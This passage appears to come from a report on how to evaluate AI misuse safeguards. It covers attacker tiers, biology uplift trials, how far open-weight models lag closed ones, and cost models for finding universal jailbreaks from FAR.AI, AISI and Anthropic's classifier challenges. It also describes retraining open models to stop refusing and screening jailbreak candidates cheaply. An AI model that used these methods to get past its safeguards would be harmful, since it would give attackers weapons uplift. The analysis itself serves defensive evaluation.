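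If novices can use a bypass, the claim that only experts can get through is true only until an expert shares one. A developer could more honestly say, for example, "Finding a bypass takes an expert several weeks, a novice can use it in an hour, and we expect to block it within two days of its becoming public." That might still be good protection, but it depends on the developer's response as well as on the classifier. A single shared bypass could matter more than many private ones because it can reach the largest group of attackers.

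Open-weight models are worse in this respect. One skilled person can retrain a model to stop refusing and upload the altered copy, and anyone who downloads it can use it without learning the technique.

Practical skill in the harmful domain spreads much more slowly than jailbreaks do, because years of laboratory practice can't be posted on a forum. Zhang draws on research that found weapons programmes were limited by a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain from doing the work. A leaked jailbreak can therefore make a casual user as good as an expert at getting answers about biology, but still much worse at using them. The gap may be smaller for cyberattacks, since a capable model can do more of the work itself.

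### Four tiers of attacker

The same model matters more to some attackers than to others. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the think tank CSIS, describes each attacker as climbing a ladder towards a harmful outcome. Attackers start with some of the rungs, such as money, materials or trained staff, and AI can add some of the missing ones. A state may already have nearly all of them, whereas a novice who gains several from AI may still lack a laboratory.

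The table describes four kinds of attacker, with approximate limits based on RAND's and Zhang's figures. The last column assumes that the developer hosts the model and can monitor it.

| Attacker | Resources | Likely route to the capability | What a safeguard could plausibly do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | One person, a few hours or days, under $1,000, little skill | Asks a popular model directly, or copies a public jailbreak | Stop most of them, as long as no easy method is circulating |
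| Persistent novice | One person or a few, weeks or months, up to about $50,000, little domain knowledge | Tries many jailbreaks and new accounts, buys a method, or switches to an open-weight model | Add cost and delay, and catch some through their repeated attempts |
| Skilled small team | About ten people, several months, up to $1 million, real expertise | Develops its own bypass, retrains an open-weight model, or works largely without AI | Slow the team down and sometimes expose it, but not reliably block it |
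| State-backed group | 100 people or more, a year or longer, $10 million or more | Uses its own experts and models, or steals a model's weights | Very little; protecting the weights matters more |

A developer could reasonably aim a safeguard at only the attackers in the top two rows, but it would then need to say so and deal with the other two groups separately, as Clymer and colleagues require. A block rate measured on simple harmful requests mainly shows how well the safeguard works against casual users. For a persistent novice, the developer also needs to know whether the safeguard still works on the fiftieth attempt and after the third banned account.

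One objection is that real offenders don't fit into tiers. Aum Shinrikyo wasn't a state, but it spent more on sarin than the entire budget of RAND's typical state operation. The graduate researcher has a casual user's money and a skilled team's knowledge. People can also move between tiers as they learn, recruit friends or come into money.

This is a good reason to use the table mainly to set the conditions of a test, rather than to describe everyone who might attack. Developers couldn't test all 12,500 combinations of tiers that Zhang's attributes allow (5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 4), but they don't need to. If a safeguard holds against testers who are at least as strong as a particular offender on every attribute, including skill at jailbreaking, it will probably hold against that offender too. A developer can therefore choose a few demanding profiles that together cover the attackers it worries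 about.

Suppose a safeguard stops novices who have $50,000 and three months. They have more money than the graduate researcher but know much less microbiology, so we can't conclude from their failure that the researcher would fail too. The developer would have to run another test with a trained biologist, or state that its claim doesn't cover trained biologists.

A developer also can't learn from the tiers how many attackers of each kind exist. Records of past offenders help with estimates for the lower tiers, but they probably undercount attackers in the top one. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew about had never become public.

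## Establishing what the attacker could do without the model

A developer that has identified the kind of attacker it is concerned about still needs to know what that attacker could do without the model. Suppose a model explains a laboratory technique to a biology student. Blocking the answer removes almost no risk if the student could have found the same explanation in ten minutes, but it could matter a lot if the student would have searched for a month and given up.

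### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, use "marginal risk" for the extra risk that open-weight models create compared with existing technology, closed models or some other reference point. The idea applies equally well to a hosted model. They break the analysis into six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack and with what resources.
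2. Describe the risk that exists without the models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Work out how easily people could defend against whatever the models add.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Six of seven earlier misuse studies were incomplete when checked against these steps. None of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk, though that doesn't make them wrong.

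Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases themselves. One was fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made these possible, but open models let people without any skill produce them on a laptop or phone, and there were already victims. The marginal risk was considerable. The other was the automated search for software flaws. They judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had good tools, defenders could use the same models, and nobody had evidence of attackers succeeding with open models.

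That second verdict dates from February 2024 and assumed that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight (downloadable) model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has since turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The 2024 verdict is therefore unsafe to reuse, although the paper doesn't show that criminals are using models this way. Writing down the assumptions, as the sixth step requires, lets later readers see which one to recheck.

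The result also depends heavily on what the model is compared with. A summary of the framework by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, calls an MIT study "a cautionary tale" because the study didn't include a comparison with web search. Without that comparison, a model can look dangerous for providing information that a Google search would also have found.

### Information and help

It's just as easy to make the opposite mistake and dismiss a worrying answer because the information is "already on the internet", as developers often do. It often is, but an attacker still has to find it, decide which of several conflicting accounts to trust, fit the pieces together and work out what went wrong when the first attempt fails. All the information needed to rebuild a gearbox is online, yet most car owners couldn't do it. They would be much more likely to succeed with a patient mechanic on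 the phone, even if the mechanic told them nothing that isn't in a manual.

The baseline for an attacker is what similar people manage with ordinary tools. The most direct way to measure it is to give such people a task, let some of them use a model, and compare the results. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend testing people with ordinary tools, people with the model, and the model by itself. Testing the model by itself shows whether the people using it contributed anything or just copied its answer.

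One way to measure uplift is to divide the performance of people with the model by the performance of people without it. A ratio of 5 means people performed five times as well with the model. The ratio is convenient for comparing studies, but it is the same whether the success rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 or from 1 in 10 to 5 in 10. Anyone estimating risk also needs the two success rates.

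### Novices on paper

The best-known early studies, by RAND and OpenAI in 2024, used written tasks about biological attacks and compared access to a language model with access to the internet. As Kapoor and colleagues noted at the time, neither study found that the models significantly increased access to the information an attacker would need. These results are now mostly of historical interest because the models are old. Vaccaro and colleagues count OpenAI's study among those with too few participants to detect an effect reliably.

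*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley, reports a much larger effect. (This Zhang is not the author of the attacker taxonomy.) The researchers recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, with or without models. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

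Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, a big improvement of about three and a half times. The headline result is that they were 4.16 times as accurate, but its confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer. On a test of practical virology, the novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while expert virologists using the internet scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, though, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did against them.

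The models had their normal safeguards, but 89.6% of the people using the models gave no sign of difficulty getting past those safeguards. This suggests that the safeguards did little to limit the uplift in this study, though it isn't a proper test of them because the study wasn't designed to measure how often the models refused dangerous requests.

On one task, however, a virology design problem, people with models scored lower (53.4%) than people without them (58.2%), though the difference was too small to mean much. Everyone doing this task had received the published paper that described the key method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is why the advantage disappeared. If so, much of the models' help on other tasks was in finding the right source, which supports the distinction between information that exists and information a novice can locate. The evidence is weak because the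 researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices using models scored 25.3%. The novices were evidently ignoring good answers or asking bad questions. An attacker who trusted the model might do better than these participants, at least on questions with a written answer.

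### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding trial so far, run by the research group Active Site. The group randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence. They got goals and equipment but no instructions.

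Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With only nine successes in total, this is weak evidence that the models gave no uplift. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measurements suggest that the models helped a little. Participants with models did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. On the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Pooling all the tasks after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So mid-2025 models may have done nothing for these novices or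 more than doubled their chances. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be designed to detect. The trial's results make an effect that large look unlikely for those models.

### Why paper and laboratory disagree

A written test doesn't measure whether someone can carry out an answer in the laboratory, where much of the skill is manual and visual. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to avoid contaminating a dish.

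Novices also struggle to notice when a model is wrong. In the trial, models often gave people incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Such an error can delay laboratory work by a week, though it would lose only one mark on a written test. People with models first requested materials sooner, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. Those who used the models more did no better on the cell task.

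Neither kind of study fully reproduces what an attacker could do without a model. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a real novice would have to obtain, so absolute success rates outside the trial could be much lower. They also blocked email and messaging and forbade participants to post on forums. A real attacker without a model could ask a knowledgeable friend, which would reduce the model's uplift. It's hard to say which of these differences matters more.

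For a safeguard meant to stop novices from building a biological weapon, the laboratory trial is the better guide because it tests more of what a novice would have to do. The written study is more relevant to harms done mostly on a computer. It's also a warning about what could happen in biology as people get better at using models, or as other companies' machines take over some of the handwork.

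### Experts have a different baseline

We can't infer much from this about experts. They might gain less from a model than novices because they have less to learn, or more because they can spot wrong answers and ask precise questions, which the novices found difficult. Zhang and colleagues tested experts with the internet but not with models, so their study can't settle the question.

A small improvement among experts could also matter more than a large one among novices. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 casual attackers and 10 skilled ones, the model made the casual attackers ten times as likely to succeed and only doubled the skilled attackers' chances, but it added slightly more successes among the skilled attackers. So if a trial finds that a model gives novices little help, the developer still can't conclude that the model adds little risk overall.

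Developers find it hard to rule out that their models could help experts. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive testing it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, as Zhang reports in the paper on attacker profiles.

### How fast the baseline is moving

Both 2026 studies gave their control groups the internet without AI. That was a reasonable baseline for attackers without a leading model in early 2025, when fewer good models were free to download, but it's a poor one now. An attacker who can't get help from a hosted model in December 2026 can use an open-weight model that is better than anything the participants had. A fair control group today would have such a model too, and the measured uplift from the newest hosted model would probably be smaller.

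The size of this effect depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), testing models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. In October, Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI made a similar comparison in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index of cyber ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in general ability by taking an open model's benchmark score and finding the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it.

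| Estimate | What the test covered | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Index of cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General benchmarks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

The estimates differ partly because they come from different tests. Open models seem to be closer to closed models on short tasks than on long ones that require planning. AISI found a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and the gap had narrowed by the summer. Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by an average of four months in general ability in early 2026.

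The measured lag also depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, although the model had not changed. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, and then it drops suddenly. It also leaves out models that companies keep to themselves, as Raschka points out, so open models are further behind the best models that exist.

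Open models are also getting cheap to misuse. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek. The two models had similar results on the short tasks. Safeguards on open models add little to that cost. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The same evaluation found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models in both fields, so the problem extends to biology.

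### When a safeguard runs out

A safeguard on a hosted model can keep a capability from attackers only while they have no equivalent elsewhere. For example, Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in June 2026, but from November 4 anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI then tested both models on three new simulated networks and found that they performed about equally well (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level.

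In August, a criminal group that wanted this capability would have had to steal Mythos 5, trick a trusted partner or get past the safeguards on Fable 5. By December, it could download a comparable model and run it without monitoring. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos 5 had delayed the capability by about five months. They still kept out the same people, but now did little to prevent attacks like those in AISI's tests.

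If the capability would have enabled one extra attack a month, perfect restrictions would have prevented about five attacks during the five-month gap and none after it. The delay is worth more if defenders use it. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. Five months is long enough to fix a lot of software, but probably too short to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

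The match between the two models has limits, because three simulated networks can't cover everything an attacker might want to do, and neither model completed AISI's hardest one. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also too large for a casual user to run on a laptop. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls it a "3T-class" model, meaning roughly three trillion parameters. A casual user would need to rent powerful computers or find a company that hosts the model without much supervision. A hosted model's safeguards therefore keep working against casual users for some time after they stop mattering to a skilled team.

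As long as open models lag behind closed ones, safeguards on the newest closed models restrict access to capabilities that open models don't yet have. Some people nevertheless think restricting hosted models is pointless. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a security newsletter from June 2026, made that argument in its title, but Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't arrive until November, and by then closed models had improved again. Safeguards have to keep moving to new capabilities, so a developer's report on how well it protects last year's capabilities hardly matters.

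### Moonshot's attempt to hold the baseline down

A company that releases an open model can try to leave the dangerous ability out. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This was unusual, and Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, remarks on how frankly the company described measuring and reducing its model's ability to write exploits.

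Moonshot's removal didn't keep the baseline low, though. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. The new model scored 48 points higher and would have scored 57.5 points higher without the removal, so the removal cut the increase by about a sixth. The British and American governments' AI testers had published their results for Kimi K3 in July, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall in that assessment, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. Its deliberately weakened successor came out in October and later matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

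One likely reason is that writing an exploit takes many of the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot was trying to improve. The timing of the removal may also matter. Maier explains that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If Moonshot removed material only from that later stage, someone with the weights and hacking exercises could train some of the ability back in. Filtering the data before initial training should be harder to undo.

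The removal probably still did some good. Since Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open model at its level, the best hacking model anyone could download was a little worse than it would otherwise have been. The benefit lasts only until another company releases an equally capable model without removing anything.

### When every contribution is negligible

Small marginal risks can add up when each developer compares its new model only with existing ones. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success, and each new model raises that chance by a tenth compared with the best model already available. After eight releases, the attacker's chance has more than doubled, to 2.1%, even though every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk.

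Hosted models make the problem circular. Developer A says that strengthening its safeguards would be useless because attackers would switch to developer B's model, and B says the same about A's. Both are right, and neither has a reason to go first, even though attackers would be worse off if both strengthened their safeguards. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models is open to this objection.

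Marginal risk can still be used to judge a particular safeguard despite this objection, because blocking attackers who can get the same help elsewhere prevents little harm. But the objection does show that the developer should also report risk against a fixed baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow for more than one baseline, and the internet without AI would be a sensible fixed one. The eighth developer in the example would then have to report that its model more than doubles the attacker's chance of success relative to that baseline.

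Companies can still withdraw some alternatives but not others, and it helps to separate the two. B could fix its hosted model next week, so A shouldn't treat that model as a permanent part of the baseline. A regulator could also require both companies to act at once. Nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, so whoever first releases an open model at a new level of ability bears more responsibility, because that developer can't point to an existing open equivalent.

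Comparing a model carefully with its rivals doesn't always rule out added risk. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers found that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed comparably. According to Zhang, the researchers still concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add biological capabilities.

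Someone still has to be responsible for the total increase in an attacker's chances. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their framework can show where developers need to coordinate but can't make them do it. A government could limit how far any open model may raise those chances above the fixed baseline, but only for the developers it controls. Amazon released Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, on December 1, with a score of 323 on the index that Raschka uses. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, had already been free to download for almost a month, so an American ban on Ergo would have left the best open model available.

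## Measuring what it costs to get past the safeguard

Suppose two developers each try 100 jailbreaks on the same 100 harmful requests, and both report an attack success rate of 1%. On the first developer's model, every jailbreak worked on the same single request and failed on the rest. On the second's, one jailbreak worked on every request and the other 99 never worked. An attacker could get at most one answer from the first model, but an attacker who found the right jailbreak could get all 100 from the second.

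Real attackers look for one method that works and then keep using it, and they change their approach after a refusal. The average success rate over a fixed list of attacks doesn't account for either behavior, because it measures how often someone would succeed by picking a method at random and trying it once.

Test results can change a lot when attackers are allowed to adapt. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the technology company Cisco, tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker could respond to refusals. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 looked about equally safe against single prompts, which succeeded 2.2% and 2.7% of the time. In conversations, attacks succeeded 11.2% and 24.7% of the time.

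The success rate fell instead for three of Amazon's Nova models, by 35 percentage points for one of them. Adapting is unlikely to have made the attackers weaker, because they could always open a conversation with the prompt that worked by itself. The drop more likely came from differences in the two tests' attacks and topics, since a success rate depends on the attacks as well as the model.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

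It is more useful to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to find one jailbreak that works reliably. FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard is an attempt to estimate this. Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from public sources. The components can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the researchers tested 1,000 combinations drawn at random and 500 that one experienced red-teamer chose by hand.

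They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so an attack had to get through three stages in a domain:

1. It had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests.
2. It then had to succeed on at least half of 24 new requests.
3. It finally had to succeed on at least 75% of all 72 requests, which made it a universal jailbreak for that domain.

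| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The average cost per universal jailbreak was about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is the total spent on the random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they produced.

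Skill helped even more than the counts show, because the expert had only half as many tries. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, against 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the expert's rate was about 26 times the random rate. Both methods did well and badly in the same domains, so the expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that random search had already exposed. Random search therefore seems a reasonable way to rank models, but it overstates what a skilled attacker would have to spend.

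FAR.AI's summary for general readers, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 by describing it as getting harmful information in every domain. A jailbreak counted towards the $58 figure if it was universal in any one domain, and the full results include no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

### What goes into the price

An attacker needs only one jailbreak and wouldn't test every candidate thoroughly. Timm and colleagues therefore also model a more careful spender, who tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. If the candidate survives, the attacker runs it on about a hundred requests to make sure it is reliable, and stops searching at the first one that passes. In words, the expected cost is:

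*price of a request × requests per candidate × candidates tried before one works × a correction for near-duplicates*

With slightly simplified symbols, the formula is:

**C = c × [K₁ + s(K₂ − K₁)] × (N / W) × R**

- **c** is the average price of one request, at the developer's normal rates.
- **K₁** is the number of requests in the quick screen, which is 8.
- **K₂** is the number needed for confirmation, which is 103. That is enough to distinguish fairly reliably between a jailbreak that works 85% of the time and one at the 75% threshold.
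- **s** is the average chance that a candidate passes the quick screen.
- **N** is the number of candidates in the sample.
- **W** is the number of candidates expected to pass both the screen and the confirmation.
- **R** is 1 if the successful jailbreaks are all different, and higher if many are variations on the same idea.

Suppose a request costs 10 cents, a tenth of candidates pass the screen, 50 of 1,000 pass both tests, and R is 1.2. On average, the attacker makes 17.5 requests per candidate and tries 20 candidates, so the expected cost is $0.10 × 17.5 × 20 × 1.2, or $42.

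For hacking with Grok 4.5, this method gives a cost of $206. An attacker who skipped the quick screen would spend $954, and the simple average for the same model and domain is $24. The highest figure is about 40 times the lowest, but Grok 4.5 is the cheapest model to break under all three methods. The dollar amounts are useful for comparing models, but they are not market prices.

These figures also cover only the price of using the model. They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they leave out the risk of losing accounts. Someone trying random attacks on Grok 4.5 would need to test about 16 to find a universal one. Testing each on eight plainly harmful requests would take 128 requests, so if the developer banned an account after ten, the attacker would need 13 accounts. Bans could therefore be a much bigger obstacle than the price for anyone who can spare $58.

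### What it means to find nothing

The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good results, but they don't rule out a universal jailbreak. If a share *p* of all the combinations in FAR.AI's pool would work, the chance that 1,000 independent random draws would all miss is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. After 1,000 failures, we can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the combinations work. The "rule of three" gives nearly the same answer by dividing three by the number of attempts. FAR.AI spread its draws evenly over 23 types of attack, so they weren't perfectly independent, but the approximation is close enough here.

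In a pool of 100 million combinations, 0.3% is 300,000. Fable 5 could have that many universal jailbreaks in the pool, and a test like this would still have a 5% chance of finding none.

Timm and colleagues convert this limit into a dollar cost. They report with 95% confidence that if a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol exists, finding it by random search would cost an attacker more than $14,200 on average. Some attackers would get lucky and spend less. If 0.3% of combinations worked, about one attacker in ten would find a working one within 35 tries, at roughly a tenth of the average cost.

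The same "more than $14,200" appears for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also doesn't change when the attacker uses the quick screen, although the screen changes the other prices a lot. The figure is best understood as the limit of what this test could detect, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

More importantly, the bound applies only to attacks in the pool, which excludes adaptive methods because they would have cost too much to run on so many requests. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. Automated attacks have beaten deployed classifiers. We therefore can't use the $14,200 figure to estimate what an adaptive attacker would pay, which could be less or more.

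Grading errors can also make a test find no jailbreaks when some exist. FAR.AI used automated graders, and when its staff checked 600 responses by hand, they found the graders had missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. If the graders missed a third of the successes from every attack, a biology jailbreak that always worked would score 67% and fail the 75% test. The errors must have been less even than that, because the same test found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, the graders may have missed some on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so finding none there is weaker evidence than it would be with accurate grading.

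This problem probably doesn't explain the zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The staff also checked 100 responses from each of two earlier models by the same companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks that the graders had missed.

### Newer models

The July prices are already out of date because xAI has released newer models since Grok 4.5, and they may be much harder to break. The security company F5 publishes an index of resistance to common attacks, on which a higher score is better. F5 (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25 in July. A later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* gave Grok 4.7 High 93.31, close to the scores of Anthropic's best models. However, the index has the same weakness as any test of common attacks.

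Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses attacks from the AI security company's public red-teaming competitions to estimate the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards against chemical weapons. In November 2026, the estimate was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 44% chance of at least one success against Gemini 4 Neon and 13% against GPT-6.2 Astra. But a success might produce only one harmful answer, which is much less useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak.

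Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another index on December 1. The index combines tests of whether refusals survive common attacks with tests of whether models still answer harmless questions. Like F5's and Gray Swan's figures, it doesn't measure how much an attacker would have to spend.

### Hours of expert work

Time may be a bigger problem than money for an attacker who has to invent a method. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares how long the Institute's experts took to get past the safeguards against biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known method on the older system, while the newer one took more than 7 hours and required a new method.

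AISI sets a high standard for success. Its jailbreaks reliably produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, whereas FAR.AI didn't check accuracy. By the time of the report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Those systems came out no later than October 2025, so the hours needed to jailbreak today's models could be very different. But AISI's record is a good reason to doubt that a well-defended model has no universal jailbreak.

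The same company's safeguards can be strong in one area and weak in another. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) contrasts 5 hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer that reports only its biology figure may therefore be reporting its best one. Davies also describes open-weight models as about 15 times easier to break.

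A model's resistance to attacks depended on how much work its developer had put into the safeguards. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. AISI found almost no correlation between a model's resistance and its score on a difficult science test.

Hours are easier to understand than a modelled dollar cost, but each figure comes from a few experts attacking one system. If they started again, the same experts might need 3 hours or 20 to find a jailbreak. The figures also depend on the attacker's skill, and AISI expects a novice to take far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack.

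### From 3,000 hours to one success

Anthropic's early tests of Constitutional Classifiers, the system it uses to screen conversations for dangerous content, measured effort on a larger scale. In the first test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single one that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one, but nobody found it. In February 2025, it invited the public to attack a newer version for a week, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

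The public challenge quickly produced one universal jailbreak, which is compatible with the first result. The rule of three also works roughly for hours, so if testers find nothing in 3,000 hours, the true rate could still be as high as one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. At that rate, we would expect three or four in the public challenge. The statement that testers found no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours was true, but many people could easily have taken it to mean that none existed.

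The systems were also different. The first version blocked so many harmless requests that it wasn't practical to use, and Anthropic relaxed it before the public challenge. Part of the first version's strength may have come from refusing too much.

We also can't compare these totals directly with AISI's 7 hours, because hundreds of people trying similar ideas for an evening can add up to thousands of hours without getting as far as one specialist would in a week. The average participant spent about 16 hours on Anthropic's first test and 11 on the second. A developer that reports total hours should also report how many people took part, how skilled they were and how long the most persistent ones spent.

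### Do the testers resemble the attackers?

The table compares these tests with the four kinds of attacker described earlier, assuming 40-hour weeks and a fairly determined attacker of each kind.

| Attacker | Available hours | Budget | Comparison with the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | About 20 | Under $1,000 | Slightly more time than Anthropic's average tester, but usually less skill |
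| Persistent novice | About 500 (one person for three months) | Up to $50,000 | At least 30 times the average tester's hours, and more than three times FAR.AI's $14,200 |
| Skilled small team | About 5,000 (ten people for three months) | Up to $1 million | More hours than all the testers in either Anthropic test put together |
| State-backed group | About 200,000 (100 people for a year) | $10 million or more | More than 50 times the total hours in either Anthropic test |

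A casual user could afford the $58 for Grok 4.5 but probably wouldn't have a toolkit like FAR.AI's. The relevant measure for this person is how long it takes to find a working method online and copy it, which could be a few minutes. Developers can measure that time by doing a weekly search of the places where people share jailbreaks and testing what they find.

Even the result for Fable 5 doesn't show that the safeguard would stop a persistent novice. A novice with $50,000 could spend well over $14,200 on a random search, or hire an expert instead. At an assumed $200 an hour, 7 hours of expert work would cost $1,400. The novice would still have to find an expert willing to help, which may be the hardest part.

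Even if testers fail to get past the safeguards in a few hundred hours, a team of ten skilled professionals might still succeed in three months. The developer could reasonably claim that its safeguards would slow such a team down, but to measure the delay, it would need testers with similar skill and enough time to succeed.

Testers also have advantages over real attackers. AISI works with the developers whose systems it attacks, and professional testers don't risk prison. A real attacker may have to hide their identity and replace banned accounts. If testers can send thousands of harmful requests without losing access, they are testing the classifiers without the monitoring that a real attacker would face. A developer should run some tests with account bans switched on and report those results separately, because the difference would show how much protection the bans add.

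Attackers can wait for a new jailbreak to appear, steal a legitimate customer's account or build on what others have learned. They can also choose the least protected version of a product. In Cisco's study, switching on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast cut the attack success rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. FAR.AI mostly tested models at high reasoning levels, which generally make them harder to jailbreak, so an attacker who chose a lower setting might get through more easily.

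### What a bounty can show

Developers sometimes offer a prize for breaking their safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. If nobody claims a large prize, how strongly that suggests the safeguard is hard to break depends on who tried. It is strong evidence if a hundred experts spent a month on it, but very weak evidence if they read the terms and decided that the prize wasn't worth the effort.

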